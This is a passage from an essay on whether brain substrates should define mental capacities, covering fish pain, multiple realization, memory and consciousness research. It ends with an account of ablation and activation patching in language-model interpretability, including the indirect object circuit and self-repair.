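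4. Which creatures are conscious is precisely what is in doubt.
5. Therefore, nobody can find the criterion.

By this argument, Key cannot show that every creature in pain has the structures on his list, and his critics cannot show that having a brain is the right criterion for pain. The critics also cannot cite a creature that feels pain without a mammal's brain as evidence that other mechanisms can produce pain, because Key would deny that it feels pain. Michel concludes that data alone cannot resolve the debate.

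Premise 1 is too strong. Michel describes a simple robot programmed to moan, protect the damaged part and run away whenever it meets a harmful stimulus. He thinks it would be irrational to attribute pain to this robot, partly because, as far as we know, pain requires a brain or something that works like one. By his own later argument, nobody could know that. But we can judge the robot without knowing a necessary condition for pain. We know that its program produces the moaning, and nothing in the program gives us a reason to add pain to the explanation. Explanations can be better or worse, and evidence can make pain more or less likely, without a strict criterion.

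Premise 2 leaves out the possibility that a theory could explain why a condition is necessary, as the theory of lift does for helicopters. This gap in the argument is of little practical help while no such theory of pain exists.

Premise 4 is true of fish but not of every creature. We know that people feel pain, and few researchers doubt that other mammals do. In people, we can also compare responses with and without pain. After a complete spinal cord injury, a person no longer feels a pinprick on the foot but still withdraws the foot. This suggests, but does not prove, that an isolated spinal cord produces the response without the pain. Pflüger could have said that the severed part of the cord has feelings of its own, which the person cannot report.

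However, hardly anyone in the present debate agrees with Pflüger. A critic of Key who assumes without proof that a severed spinal cord feels nothing isn't begging the question against him, because Key believes it too. They can then discuss whether a fish's brain is more like a frog's spinal cord or a rat's brain. Michel's argument is strongest on this question, because the two sides share few premises that would settle it.

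Michel recommends remaining agnostic about fish unless someone discovers that they meet a *sufficient* condition for consciousness. But to apply a condition that is sufficient in people, we again have to assume that fish resemble us in the way that matters.

### Capacities defined by what they do

Michel traces the problem to the way we define pain. Anything that can pull corks is a corkscrew, so it is easy to discover that very different devices are corkscrews. We define nociception similarly, by what causes it and what it does. But we define pain by how it feels, and two animals could respond to injury in the same way even if only one of them was in pain.

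We can recognise movement without knowing which brain area produces it. Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, pointed out that fish can swim without most of the forebrain, while primates with damage to the motor cortex are paralysed. Key replied that circuits in the spinal cord produce the rhythm of movement in both, and that the cortex controls those circuits to different degrees in different species. They disagree about the mechanism, but neither doubts that the fish is swimming. Watching the fish swim would therefore be enough to refute a claim that no animal can move without a motor cortex.

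Spatial memory is another capacity that researchers can recognise from an animal's behaviour, without first finding a hippocampus. Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues (2026), in *Fish welfare in a changing world*, report that fish can take short cuts and find their way from new starting points. Damage to one part of the pallium impairs this ability, and that part is probably the fish's counterpart of the hippocampus.

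We can define the visual detection and location of things by what a creature does, but we define conscious sight partly by how it feels, so conscious sight in animals raises the same difficulty as pain. It is plainly wrong to argue that bees cannot locate flowers because they lack V1. The argument that they have no visual experience for the same reason is no better supported, but it is much harder to refute.

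If pain had an agreed functional definition, researchers could check whether fish perform the function and headless frogs do not, but choosing the function is difficult. Godfrey-Smith suggests, as a placeholder, that an animal can feel pain if its nervous system organises flexible responses to injury, including lasting changes in behaviour. If this were used as a definition, fish would probably qualify, and that would beg the question against Key just as defining pain by the cortex begs it against his critics. A proposed function needs independent support, such as evidence that people perform it when they feel pain and not when they respond to injury unconsciously. Some philosophers would seek that support by treating pain as a natural kind, whose nature science could discover as it discovered the nature of gold.

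### The fish pain debate by 2026

Recent work has concentrated on finding behaviour that does not occur without feeling. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, propose ignoring any supposed sign of feeling that also appears in plants and protozoa, in spinal cords cut off from the brain (as in the decapitated frog), in mammals and birds without a cerebrum, or in people who are unaware of the stimulus. Such subjects can withdraw from a stimulus, appear emotional, and react less after a painkiller. If a fish does only these things, its behaviour is not good evidence that it feels pain. The method assumes that none of these subjects feels anything, which most people on both sides would grant.

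A promising test is *trace conditioning*, in which an animal has to connect a signal with something that happens after a short gap. Shriver cites a study in which people learned the connection only if they were aware of it, but didn't need awareness when there was no gap. Rey Planellas and colleagues report that fish can do trace conditioning, and that it depends on the same part of the pallium as their spatial memory. This is better evidence than a reflex, though the link between trace conditioning and awareness is another finding about people. *Animal sentience*, a 2022 review, similarly recommends borrowing methods from research on human vision that separate conscious from unconscious perception, and calls for better ways to do this for feelings such as pain.

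Anatomists have also become less willing to say that the fish brain has nothing like a cortex. Rey Planellas and colleagues say that the fish pallium is homologous to the mammalian cortex (both derive from the same structure in a common ancestor) and might play a central role in pain. They add that, on some prominent theories, the brainstem and neighbouring structures could be enough for awareness. *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)* (2026) quotes a European Food Safety Authority panel's conclusion that some fish have brain structures "potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear".

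Key had already accepted in 2014 that part of the pallium is probably homologous to the neocortex, so the homology does not refute him. He objected to how the pallium is organised. Evidence that the pallium supports memory, learned fear and flexible decisions is more relevant, because it casts doubt on his view that avoidance in fish is reflexive. But Rey Planellas and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of pain in fish is still limited, and that researchers have repeated very few of the studies in other species or settings.

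Both sides now accept that they cannot conclusively prove their case. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* (2025), which is mainly about crustaceans, notes that scientists who report evidence of pain in animals have repeatedly said they cannot prove it. It also quotes Key's admission that no single experiment could at present prove that fish do not feel pain, and infers that there must be some possibility that they do. This is correct but establishes little, since there is also some possibility that a frog's spinal cord feels pain.

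Decisions about how to treat fish depend on how likely they are to feel pain and how much harm it would involve. Jones cites an estimate that people catch about 1 to 2.7 trillion wild fish a year, so even a modest probability of pain could justify precautions. That probability is hard to estimate, but it is surely higher for fish than for the spinal cord. Fish will give up a better tank to reach a painkiller, and they learn to fear a signal that precedes a shock. The headless frogs wiped away acid and swam around a jar, which is remarkable for an animal without a brain but much weaker evidence of pain.

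## The case for letting the substrate define the capacity

People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical composition. Chemists now identify water with H2O. If a clear, drinkable liquid on another planet had an entirely different composition, most philosophers would say that it was not water, and nobody would accuse them of begging the question. Perhaps neuroscientists could likewise discover what vision, memory or pain is, and then use that discovery to decide whether an unfamiliar creature has it.

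In the 1950s, some philosophers argued that sensations are brain processes in the way that water is H2O, a view called the mind-brain identity theory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that this requires a one-to-one match, so that everything that is water is H2O and everything that is H2O is water. The match is necessary but not sufficient, because kidneys and hearts might always occur together and still be two things.

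### How a discovery can enter a definition

The chemical definition of water avoids circularity because of the order in which people arrived at it:

1. They picked out samples of water by how it looked, tasted and behaved.
2. Chemists found that the samples shared a composition.
3. The composition explained how water behaves, such as why an electric current splits it into hydrogen and oxygen.
4. Chemists used the composition to classify doubtful samples.

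The search for a shared composition could have failed, as it did for jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

The same procedure would not lead from vision to V1, because the samples an investigator starts from would include birds, fish and insects, which see without a V1. The comparison with water therefore supports defining some capacities by a substrate, if the evidence is favorable, but it does not support defining vision by V1.

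A brain area can also help pick out a capacity without becoming part of what the word means. If you point out a colleague at a party as the man in the blue hat, I can use the hat to find him, but he is still your colleague when he takes it off. Similarly, a researcher could use "early vision" to refer to whatever V1 does in people, and then look for the same process in an animal that has no V1, which would be pointless if V1 were part of the meaning.

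Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, applies this distinction to the names of brain areas. Broca's area got its name because Paul Broca thought it produced speech. Researchers now think that speech production involves a wider set of frontal areas and that Broca's area also does other things, such as helping to process musical structure, but they have kept the name. Figdor says that, for the same reason, it is not a conceptual truth that visual cortex is for vision, and one can say without contradiction that it processes sounds.

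Researchers can also benefit from proposing an identity before they have much evidence for it. Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, argue that scientists usually treat identities as hypotheses that guide research rather than as conclusions. If two descriptions apply to one thing, whatever is true of it under one description must be true of it under the other. Someone who identifies visual processing in the cortex with activity in V1 must therefore expect V1 to do everything the cortex does for vision.

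Bechtel and McCauley describe how this hypothesis failed. Studies of soldiers wounded in the Russo-Japanese War and the First World War helped establish that the occipital lobe contains a map of the visual field. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in V1 respond to bars at particular orientations. This confirmed that V1 was visual but suggested that it performed only an early stage in the analysis of shape. Researchers then found further maps in neighbouring areas, as well as cells that respond to wavelength in V4, to motion in V5, and to particular shapes in the temporal lobe. They replaced the single identity claim with several more detailed ones.

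This history is a good argument for taking the substrate seriously, since researchers used the hypothesis about V1 to decide where to look. But this worked only because they treated it as a hypothesis. If they had defined cortical vision as activity in V1, they could not have counted the cells in V5 as evidence against the hypothesis.

### The argument from multiple realization

Most philosophers gave up the identity theory after Hilary Putnam attacked it in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out his argument like this:

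1. Distinct physical kinds can realize at least some mental kinds.
2. If distinct physical kinds can realize a mental kind, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind.

Putnam's examples included pain and hunger, which he attributed to mammals, reptiles and octopuses. Hunger is the better example, because whether octopuses feel pain is disputed. An identity theorist would have to find one physical-chemical state that all these animals share whenever they are hungry, and do the same for every other mental state. A single exception would refute the theory. Putnam proposed instead that a mental state is a functional state, defined by its causes, effects and relations to other states. Physically different animals could then share a mental state, much as different computers can run the same program.

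David Lewis answered that identities can hold within a limited domain. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" seem inconsistent until we learn that one was last week's number and the other is this week's. Pain might similarly be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. The same happens in physics, where temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules in a gas but must be something else in a vacuum, which can have a temperature without containing any molecules.

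Lewis's reply saves the identity theory, but it doesn't justify using a human brain area to decide what other animals can do, because pain in those animals may be a different physical state.

Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument in 1974 to every science above physics. Economists make generalisations about payments, which people can make with strings of shells, banknotes or cheques. A physicist who tried to define a payment would need a list of the form

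*x* is a payment if and only if *x* is P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or ...,

where each P is a different kind of physical event. Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would appear in any law of physics. Economics therefore has its own kinds, and by the same reasoning so does psychology.

Polger and Shapiro (2023), in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, reply that Fodor chose a bad example in Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If some coins have lost metal through wear or clipping, people spend those and save the heavier ones. The law therefore depends heavily on what the coins are made of. This is a fair point about Gresham's law, but it doesn't rule out that cheques and coins are both ways of paying.

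They object more generally that leaving details out of a description does not change the thing described. Water is still H2O if someone calls it "the stuff that fills the oceans". Similarly, they argue that being able to describe thinking as computation doesn't settle whether a machine could think. Stomachs are not computers, even though we can describe digestion as a function that takes in undigested food and outputs digested food.

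### The same function in different ways

Even if minds could have different substrates, it is an empirical question whether animals on Earth actually have the same capacities through different mechanisms, and the evidence is more mixed than Putnam expected.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, point out that neuroscientists considered function while mapping the brain, not just afterwards. In the early twentieth century Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas by differences in their cells and layers, because he thought these differences would matter for function. He compared 55 species and gave corresponding areas the same number. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque, partly by how each area represents the visual field. Bechtel and Mundale argue that comparisons between species would not have been so useful if different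 species performed the same functions in very different ways.

They also think that Putnam compared minds and brains at different levels of detail, or *grains*. At a coarse grain, a hungry person and a hungry octopus are in the same state because both look for food, though they look for different food in different ways. Anyone who ignores these differences in behaviour should also ignore many of the differences between the brains. At a grain fine enough to distinguish the brains, the two kinds of hunger also differ.

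*Testing Multiple Readability* objects that Bechtel and Mundale used the wrong evidence. Most of their comparisons concern areas that monkeys and humans inherited from a common ancestor, so those areas are likely to work alike. A proper test would use traits that evolved separately, such as the visual systems of insects and mammals. Bechtel and Mundale also noted that researchers expect damage to an area to cause the same deficit in anyone. *Brain lesions and multiple realization* considers it an overinterpretation to infer identical mechanisms from this, because damage to V1 could blind two people even if their V1s had worked somewhat differently.

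Polger and Shapiro set a demanding standard for real cases of multiple realization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises as "differently the same". A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one do not meet it, because the difference in metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. Insect and human eyes also fail. Described coarsely, they do the same thing in the same way, since both detect light with pigments, but described finely, they do different things in different ways, since they respond to different ranges of light. Shapiro also rejects the rewired ferrets as a case, arguing that the differences in their brains explain only why they saw less well than normal ferrets. In their 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro doubt that multiple realization is at all general in the cognitive sciences.

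It would be unreasonable to require exactly equal performance. A quartz clock keeps better time than a pendulum clock, but both keep time. Polger and Shapiro require only that the physical differences be greater than the functional ones. But nobody has a common scale for comparing a difference in wiring with a difference in eyesight, which may be why others have applied similar standards and reached different conclusions. Fang (2018), in *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology*, argues that Polger and Shapiro's criterion admits more cases than they suppose, and Weiskopf (2020) argues that different species have arrived at common functions in early vision through different mechanisms.

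In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett look for multiple realization within a single species. In macaques, the bands of V1 cells that favour one eye or the other vary in size between individuals. Even in adult animals, some of the tiny spines through which neurons receive signals appear or disappear over months. If the animals' visual abilities stay the same, slightly different circuits must be producing them. Aizawa and Gillett admit that nobody has yet traced this variation all the way to a particular psychological property, so their evidence is incomplete.

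Aizawa has also described *compensatory differences*, in which a change in one relevant property cancels a change in another. Electrical resistance is a simple illustration. The resistance of a wire is

*R* = *ρL*/*A*,

where *ρ* depends on the material, *L* is the length and *A* is the cross-sectional area. A wire that is twice as long and has twice the cross-section has exactly the same resistance. The two wires differ in properties that matter to resistance, yet the result is identical, so different realizations need not produce different functions. If neurons compensate for one another in this way, multiple realization could be very common. But it would be a modest kind, and would not show that silicon could do the work of neurons.

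Figdor's evidence comes from redundancy between unlike structures. Price and Friston scanned healthy people doing tasks such as matching words to pictures, and patients who did the tasks at normal levels despite damage to the areas that healthy people activated. The patients activated entirely different areas. Figdor accepts that whether this is multiple realization depends on how one counts functions, and suggests a cautious policy of counting different structures as multiple realizations only if they carry out the same strategy. By that standard, people who read a word by its spelling and people who recognise it whole would not qualify, and the patients would qualify only if they did the task in the usual way.

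Both sides sometimes assumed that multiple realization would make the brain irrelevant to psychology. If it did, the success of neuroscience would be evidence against multiple realization. Figdor rejects this assumption, as do Aizawa and Gillett, and *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) uses chess to explain why. People can play chess with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer. But someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from how the pieces look, since the eight in the front row look alike and also move alike. A pawn's shape can therefore be evidence of its role, even though a pawn needs no particular shape.

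V1 can be a clue of the same kind. Studying it has taught researchers a lot about what seeing involves, including steps that would have been hard to guess from behaviour. A definition of vision could mention some of those steps without mentioning V1. How detailed the definition should be depends on its purpose. A coarse definition is enough for asking whether bees find flowers by sight, but someone designing an implant for a blind person may need one that covers only human vision.

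### Materials and inner organisation

Even a purely functional definition might restrict what a mind can be made of. One thought experiment replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, and supposes that nothing else changes. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that such a replacement is much harder than it sounds, because neurons do more than exchange electrical pulses. They respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue, and interact with astrocytes, cells that help to regulate the connections between neurons. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. A chip that copied all of this at the right speed might have to be very similar to a neuron.

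Cao's argument is the best reason to think that materials matter, because it doesn't assume that only neurons can support a mind. Cao starts with what neurons do and asks what else could do it. But the strength of the argument depends on how much of what neurons do is part of the capacity. Cao applies it mainly to the full range of mental states in ordinary life, and is agnostic or even optimistic about other ways of realizing very specific capacities. Detecting a light is one of these specific capacities, but feeling pain may not be. Nobody knows whether the spread of nitric oxide matters to pain or is just part of how brains happen to produce it.

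A definition could instead restrict how a system is organised inside, whatever its materials. Ned Block argued for this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by imagining a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because it only looks up what its programmers had worked out.

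No such machine could exist. If the judge had 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, the machine would need a different stored reply for each of 1,000ⁿ possible histories after *n* turns. After 27 turns that is 10⁸¹, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Cao uses this impossibility to defend functionalism, since a machine that could not exist is not a case of the right functions without a mind. Block needed only the *idea* of the machine to be coherent, because he was attacking the view that intelligence is by definition a capacity to behave in certain ways. His example succeeds against that view, but good conversation is still some evidence of intelligence, since any real system that kept up a long and varied conversation would need some method other than looking up whole conversations.

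Block's conclusion is weaker than a requirement for neurons or a particular brain area, since he allowed that beings who process information very differently from us could be intelligent. The table compares three requirements that a definition of vision might include. For vision, the lookup table would store a response to every possible sequence of images.

| Requirement | Lookup table | Silicon system | Bee | Typical human |
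|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable inner organisation | Fails | Could pass | Could pass | Passes |
| Living neurons | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| V1 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

If Block's example is persuasive, it supports the requirement in the top row but not the others. A critic might say that bees fail that requirement too, if "suitable" means organised like a human visual system. The requirement begs the question unless there is some reason to call a kind of organisation suitable besides the fact that humans have it. Block had such a reason, because retrieving a stored answer is different from working it out.

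### Memory and the hippocampus

Memory is a better test of the substrate view than vision, because discoveries about the brain have already changed how psychologists classify it. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of patient H.M.'s temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he could still learn new motor skills. Such cases helped persuade psychologists that "memory" covers several capacities. Aizawa and Gillett call this kind of division "splitting a kind", and argue that scientists do not automatically split a kind when they find different mechanisms, but also consider whether the division is useful in psychology.

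Splitting memory in this way did not make the hippocampus part of its definition. Bees remember where flowers are, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that they rely on structures called mushroom bodies instead. Animals with and without a hippocampus might share a substrate at a smaller scale. John Bickle points to a chain of molecular signals that helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. Experimenters have altered a single protein in this chain to produce animals that have normal short-term memory but cannot form long-term memories.

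Basic cellular machinery is a much better candidate for defining memory than a brain area, since it does not exclude insects in advance. Aizawa replies that the proteins differ between species, which raises the problem of grain again. Many tissues also use the same machinery, so its presence is not sufficient for memory, and researchers still have to test whether the animal remembers anything.

A dispute about *working memory* shows how a substrate can become part of a definition without anyone noticing. Working memory is the ability to hold a little information in mind briefly, such as a phone number while dialling it. On the traditional view, damage to the hippocampus impairs long-term memory but spares working memory. But Hannula, Tranel and Cohen (2006) found that patients with hippocampal damage had trouble remembering which face went with which scene, or where objects were in a scene,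 even after only a few seconds. This suggests that some working memory depends on the hippocampus.

Jeneson and Squire defended the traditional view in *Working memory, long-term memory, and medial temporal lobe function* (2012), arguing that a task with a short delay may still depend on long-term memory. If the task involves more than working memory can hold, even healthy people have to use long-term memory, and patients will fail because theirs is damaged.

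One objection is that this makes the traditional view impossible to refute. Whenever patients fail a task with a short delay, defenders of the view can say that the task must have exceeded working memory. "Working memory does not need the hippocampus" would then be true by definition, because "working memory" would mean whatever hippocampal damage spares. This is the same mistake as defining vision by V1, except that the definition excludes a brain area instead of requiring one.

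The defenders can avoid the circle if they can tell which tasks exceed working memory without looking at the patients, and they have offered two ways to do this. One is to measure capacity in healthy people, who can usually hold about three or four simple objects in mind. Jeneson, Wixted and colleagues (2012) showed patients and healthy volunteers up to six coloured squares and later asked whether one had changed colour. After one second, the patients did as well as the volunteers however many squares there were. After longer delays, of up to eight seconds, they did as well with few squares but worse with many.

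Another way to tell whether a task relies on information held in mind or on long-term memory is to distract healthy people during the delay. Distraction should disrupt information they are holding in mind, but not information in long-term memory. Shrager and colleagues (2008) classified tasks this way and found that patients tended to perform normally on tasks where distraction hurt healthy people's performance, and poorly on tasks where it did not.

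These results could have come out otherwise, so the traditional view is a finding and not merely a definition. However, people can hold fewer complex objects in mind than simple ones, so a defender could explain away almost any failure by saying the objects were too complex. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure the limit for those particular objects in healthy people before testing the patients. If patients then failed with one or two objects, well within the limit, and distraction also impaired healthy people on the same task, that would be strong evidence against the traditional view.

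### Consciousness as a natural kind

For working memory, healthy people provide an independent measure. For consciousness in animals, the difficulty is that nobody agrees on the measure. Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne proposed a way round this in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* (2010), which treats consciousness as a *natural kind*, a category like water whose members share an underlying nature. Their strategy goes roughly like this:

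1. Start with people who can report whether they are conscious of something.
2. Look for other abilities and brain responses that tend to accompany those reports.
3. If these form a cluster, look for a mechanism that explains why they occur together.
4. Use the cluster and the mechanism to judge people who cannot report, and revise the original tests if they fit badly.

Shea and Bayne discuss a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state after a brain injury. When researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her home, scans showed brain activity like that of healthy people following the same instructions. She could not report anything, but following instructions over many seconds is one of a cluster of things that normally accompany conscious experience. If that cluster is real, her responses are evidence that she was conscious.

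In *Tests for Consciousness in Humans and Beyond* (2024), Bayne and colleagues recommend repeating this process as tests move from one population to another. Researchers might try a test that works in healthy adults on patients with brain injuries, then on infants or other animals, checking at each stage whether the various signs still agree. No single sign has to be infallible. Early thermometer makers had a similar problem, because they had no perfect thermometer to check the others against, but they could compare several imperfect ones.

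This strategy is the best answer to Michel's argument that nobody can test a criterion for consciousness without already knowing which creatures are conscious. It doesn't need a necessary condition at the start, and it allows evidence to make it more or less likely that a creature is conscious. It could also justify including a substrate in the definition of consciousness. If one brain mechanism explained the whole cluster, and creatures without it lacked the other signs too, its absence would be evidence that a creature was not conscious.

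However, this approach only partly avoids the circularity. Consciousness might be like jade, with different mechanisms behind similar signs. A creature could then lack the human mechanism and still be conscious. Many animals will also show some of the signs but not others, and we can't tell from the cluster of signs in humans which ones matter most.

Choosing how to describe the mechanism is harder still. Suppose people consciously see something only when the cortex amplifies a signal and spreads it widely. The mechanism could be amplification *by the cortex*, which would exclude fish, or *by any suitable network*, which might include them. In ordinary people the two descriptions always apply together, so studying more of them cannot show which is right. It would help to study someone who had lost the cortical mechanism, recovered similar processing elsewhere in the brain, and again reported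 experiences. The patients who felt pain without a working insula provide this kind of evidence about one area of the cortex, but there is no comparably clear evidence about the cortex as a whole.

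## Removing and replacing components of artificial neural networks

Researchers who study artificial neural networks also remove and activate parts, but networks are much easier to experiment on than brains. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that researchers know a network's causal structure down to each parameter, can read every variable at once, and can carry out long chains of interventions quickly. Researchers can also undo an intervention completely, for example by putting back a component they removed, so they can use the same network for every test. A neuroscientist would need many animals, each with a slightly different lesion and a brain that starts to reorganise immediately.

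A network's parameters have no obvious meaning, so it isn't clear whether the right part to study is a neuron, a group of neurons or something else. The microprocessor study showed how little one can learn by removing every part in turn.

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Most language models are *transformers*, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and update the list in a series of *layers*. A typical layer has two kinds of component:

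- *Attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, and copies information mainly from those with high weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to them.
- An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) consists of many simple units, called neurons, and processes each token's list separately.

Each component adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns this total into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability. A component's *activations* are the numbers it produces on a particular input. They vary with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

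### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution while the rest of the network runs as usual. The simplest method sets the component's output to zero. But later components may depend on its usual level of output, so researchers often substitute its average output over many inputs, or its output on an unrelated input.

*Activation patching* is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

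1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for the other components.

Ablating a component might spoil the answer because the component registers that the text is in English, or that it states a location. The patch leaves the language and the kind of statement unchanged, since both prompts are English statements about where a landmark is. It therefore cannot detect a component that does the same thing on both prompts, however much the answer depends on it. Such a component is like the virus in Mackie's influenza example.

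Researchers usually use a *clean* prompt, on which the model gives the answer they want to explain, and a *corrupted* prompt, on which it doesn't. They can patch in either direction. *Denoising* puts clean activations into a corrupted run, and if the answer returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. *Noising* puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and if the answer disappears, the clean activations were necessary to maintain it. Both results hold only in the circumstances of the test, because everything the patch does not affect is corrupted in denoising and clean in noising.

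Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that the tests are not symmetric. In both circuits, components A and B feed into C, and C determines the answer. In one, C is on only if both A and B are on, and in the other, C is on if either is. All three components are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| Patch | C = A and B | C = A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: clean A into the corrupted run | C stays off | C turns on |
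| Noising: corrupted A into the clean run | C turns off | C stays on |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A. Denoising therefore misses both A and B in the AND circuit, and noising misses both in the OR circuit. In the earlier formula for redundant pathways, "(A and B) or C", noising one part at a time finds nothing, and denoising finds only C.

Denoising can also make a component look more self-sufficient than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising shows that the neuron alone is sufficient, because its clean activation already contains the result of the head's work. Denoising the neuron thus bypasses the head,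 much as stimulating the visual cortex bypasses the retina.

The choice of measurement also matters. Adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the *logit difference*, which is the right answer's logit minus a particular wrong answer's logit. However, a patch that only lowers the wrong answer's logit also increases this difference.

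### The indirect object circuit

In the best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between their logits was 3.56.

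Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They looked for heads that directly affected the two names' logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The *circuit* they proposed, meaning the part of the network responsible for this behaviour, contains 26 heads in seven classes. Its main steps are:

1. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has occurred before.
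2. *S-inhibition heads* carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John".
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two other classes help detect the repetition. *Negative name movers* lower the logit of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely.

Besides identifying which heads were necessary, the researchers checked whether the name movers copy names. They calculated what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model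 gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another "John" instead caused no such errors. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but a list of necessary parts could not provide such a specific prediction.

To evaluate the circuit, they ablated heads by substituting average activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and F the average logit difference. They set three criteria:

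| Criterion | What should hold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | The gap was 0.46, so C achieved 87% of M's performance |
| Completeness | The two stay close after removing any set of heads K from both | The gap was small for most sets tried, but reached 3.09 for the worst |
| Minimality | For every head in C there is some set K such that, once K is gone, losing the head matters | Every head made a difference of at least 1% of F(M) |

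Minimality resembles Mackie's requirement that each part of a sufficient condition be non-redundant. It lets researchers keep an attention head whose removal alone would have no effect, provided that removing it has an effect once its substitutes are gone.

Completeness is required because a faithful circuit can omit other components that also produce the answer. If a model contains two separate circuits and either can produce the answer, one of them alone will be perfectly faithful. But if that circuit is removed, the model still works, even though every component in the explanation is gone. The circuit of Wang and colleagues passed the completeness test when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. It failed when they searched for the worst set to remove, which left a gap between the circuit and the model of 87% of the original logit difference. They could not check every set,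 since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. A smaller circuit without the negative heads or the backup heads described below was about as faithful as the full one, so a test of faithfulness alone would not have shown that these heads were missing.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup heads, had contributed little before but were now copying the name. Such a small drop would usually be taken to show that the name movers were barely necessary, even though they did most of the copying in the intact model. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads might have resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

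### Compensation in other models

Dropout cannot be the general explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a model trained without it. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked answer. The *total effect* is how much that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets the rest of the network respond. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation could also have disrupted later layers.

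When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the favoured answer, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

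When a component is ablated, another may take over its role, but a network can also appear to repair itself without any such replacement. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate this with arithmetic. Suppose that an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's reaction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The network seems to have repaired 0.7 of the damage, but nothing has replaced the missing component, and the later one has only stopped subtracting.

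Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several models as the models processed ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the network did better without the head.

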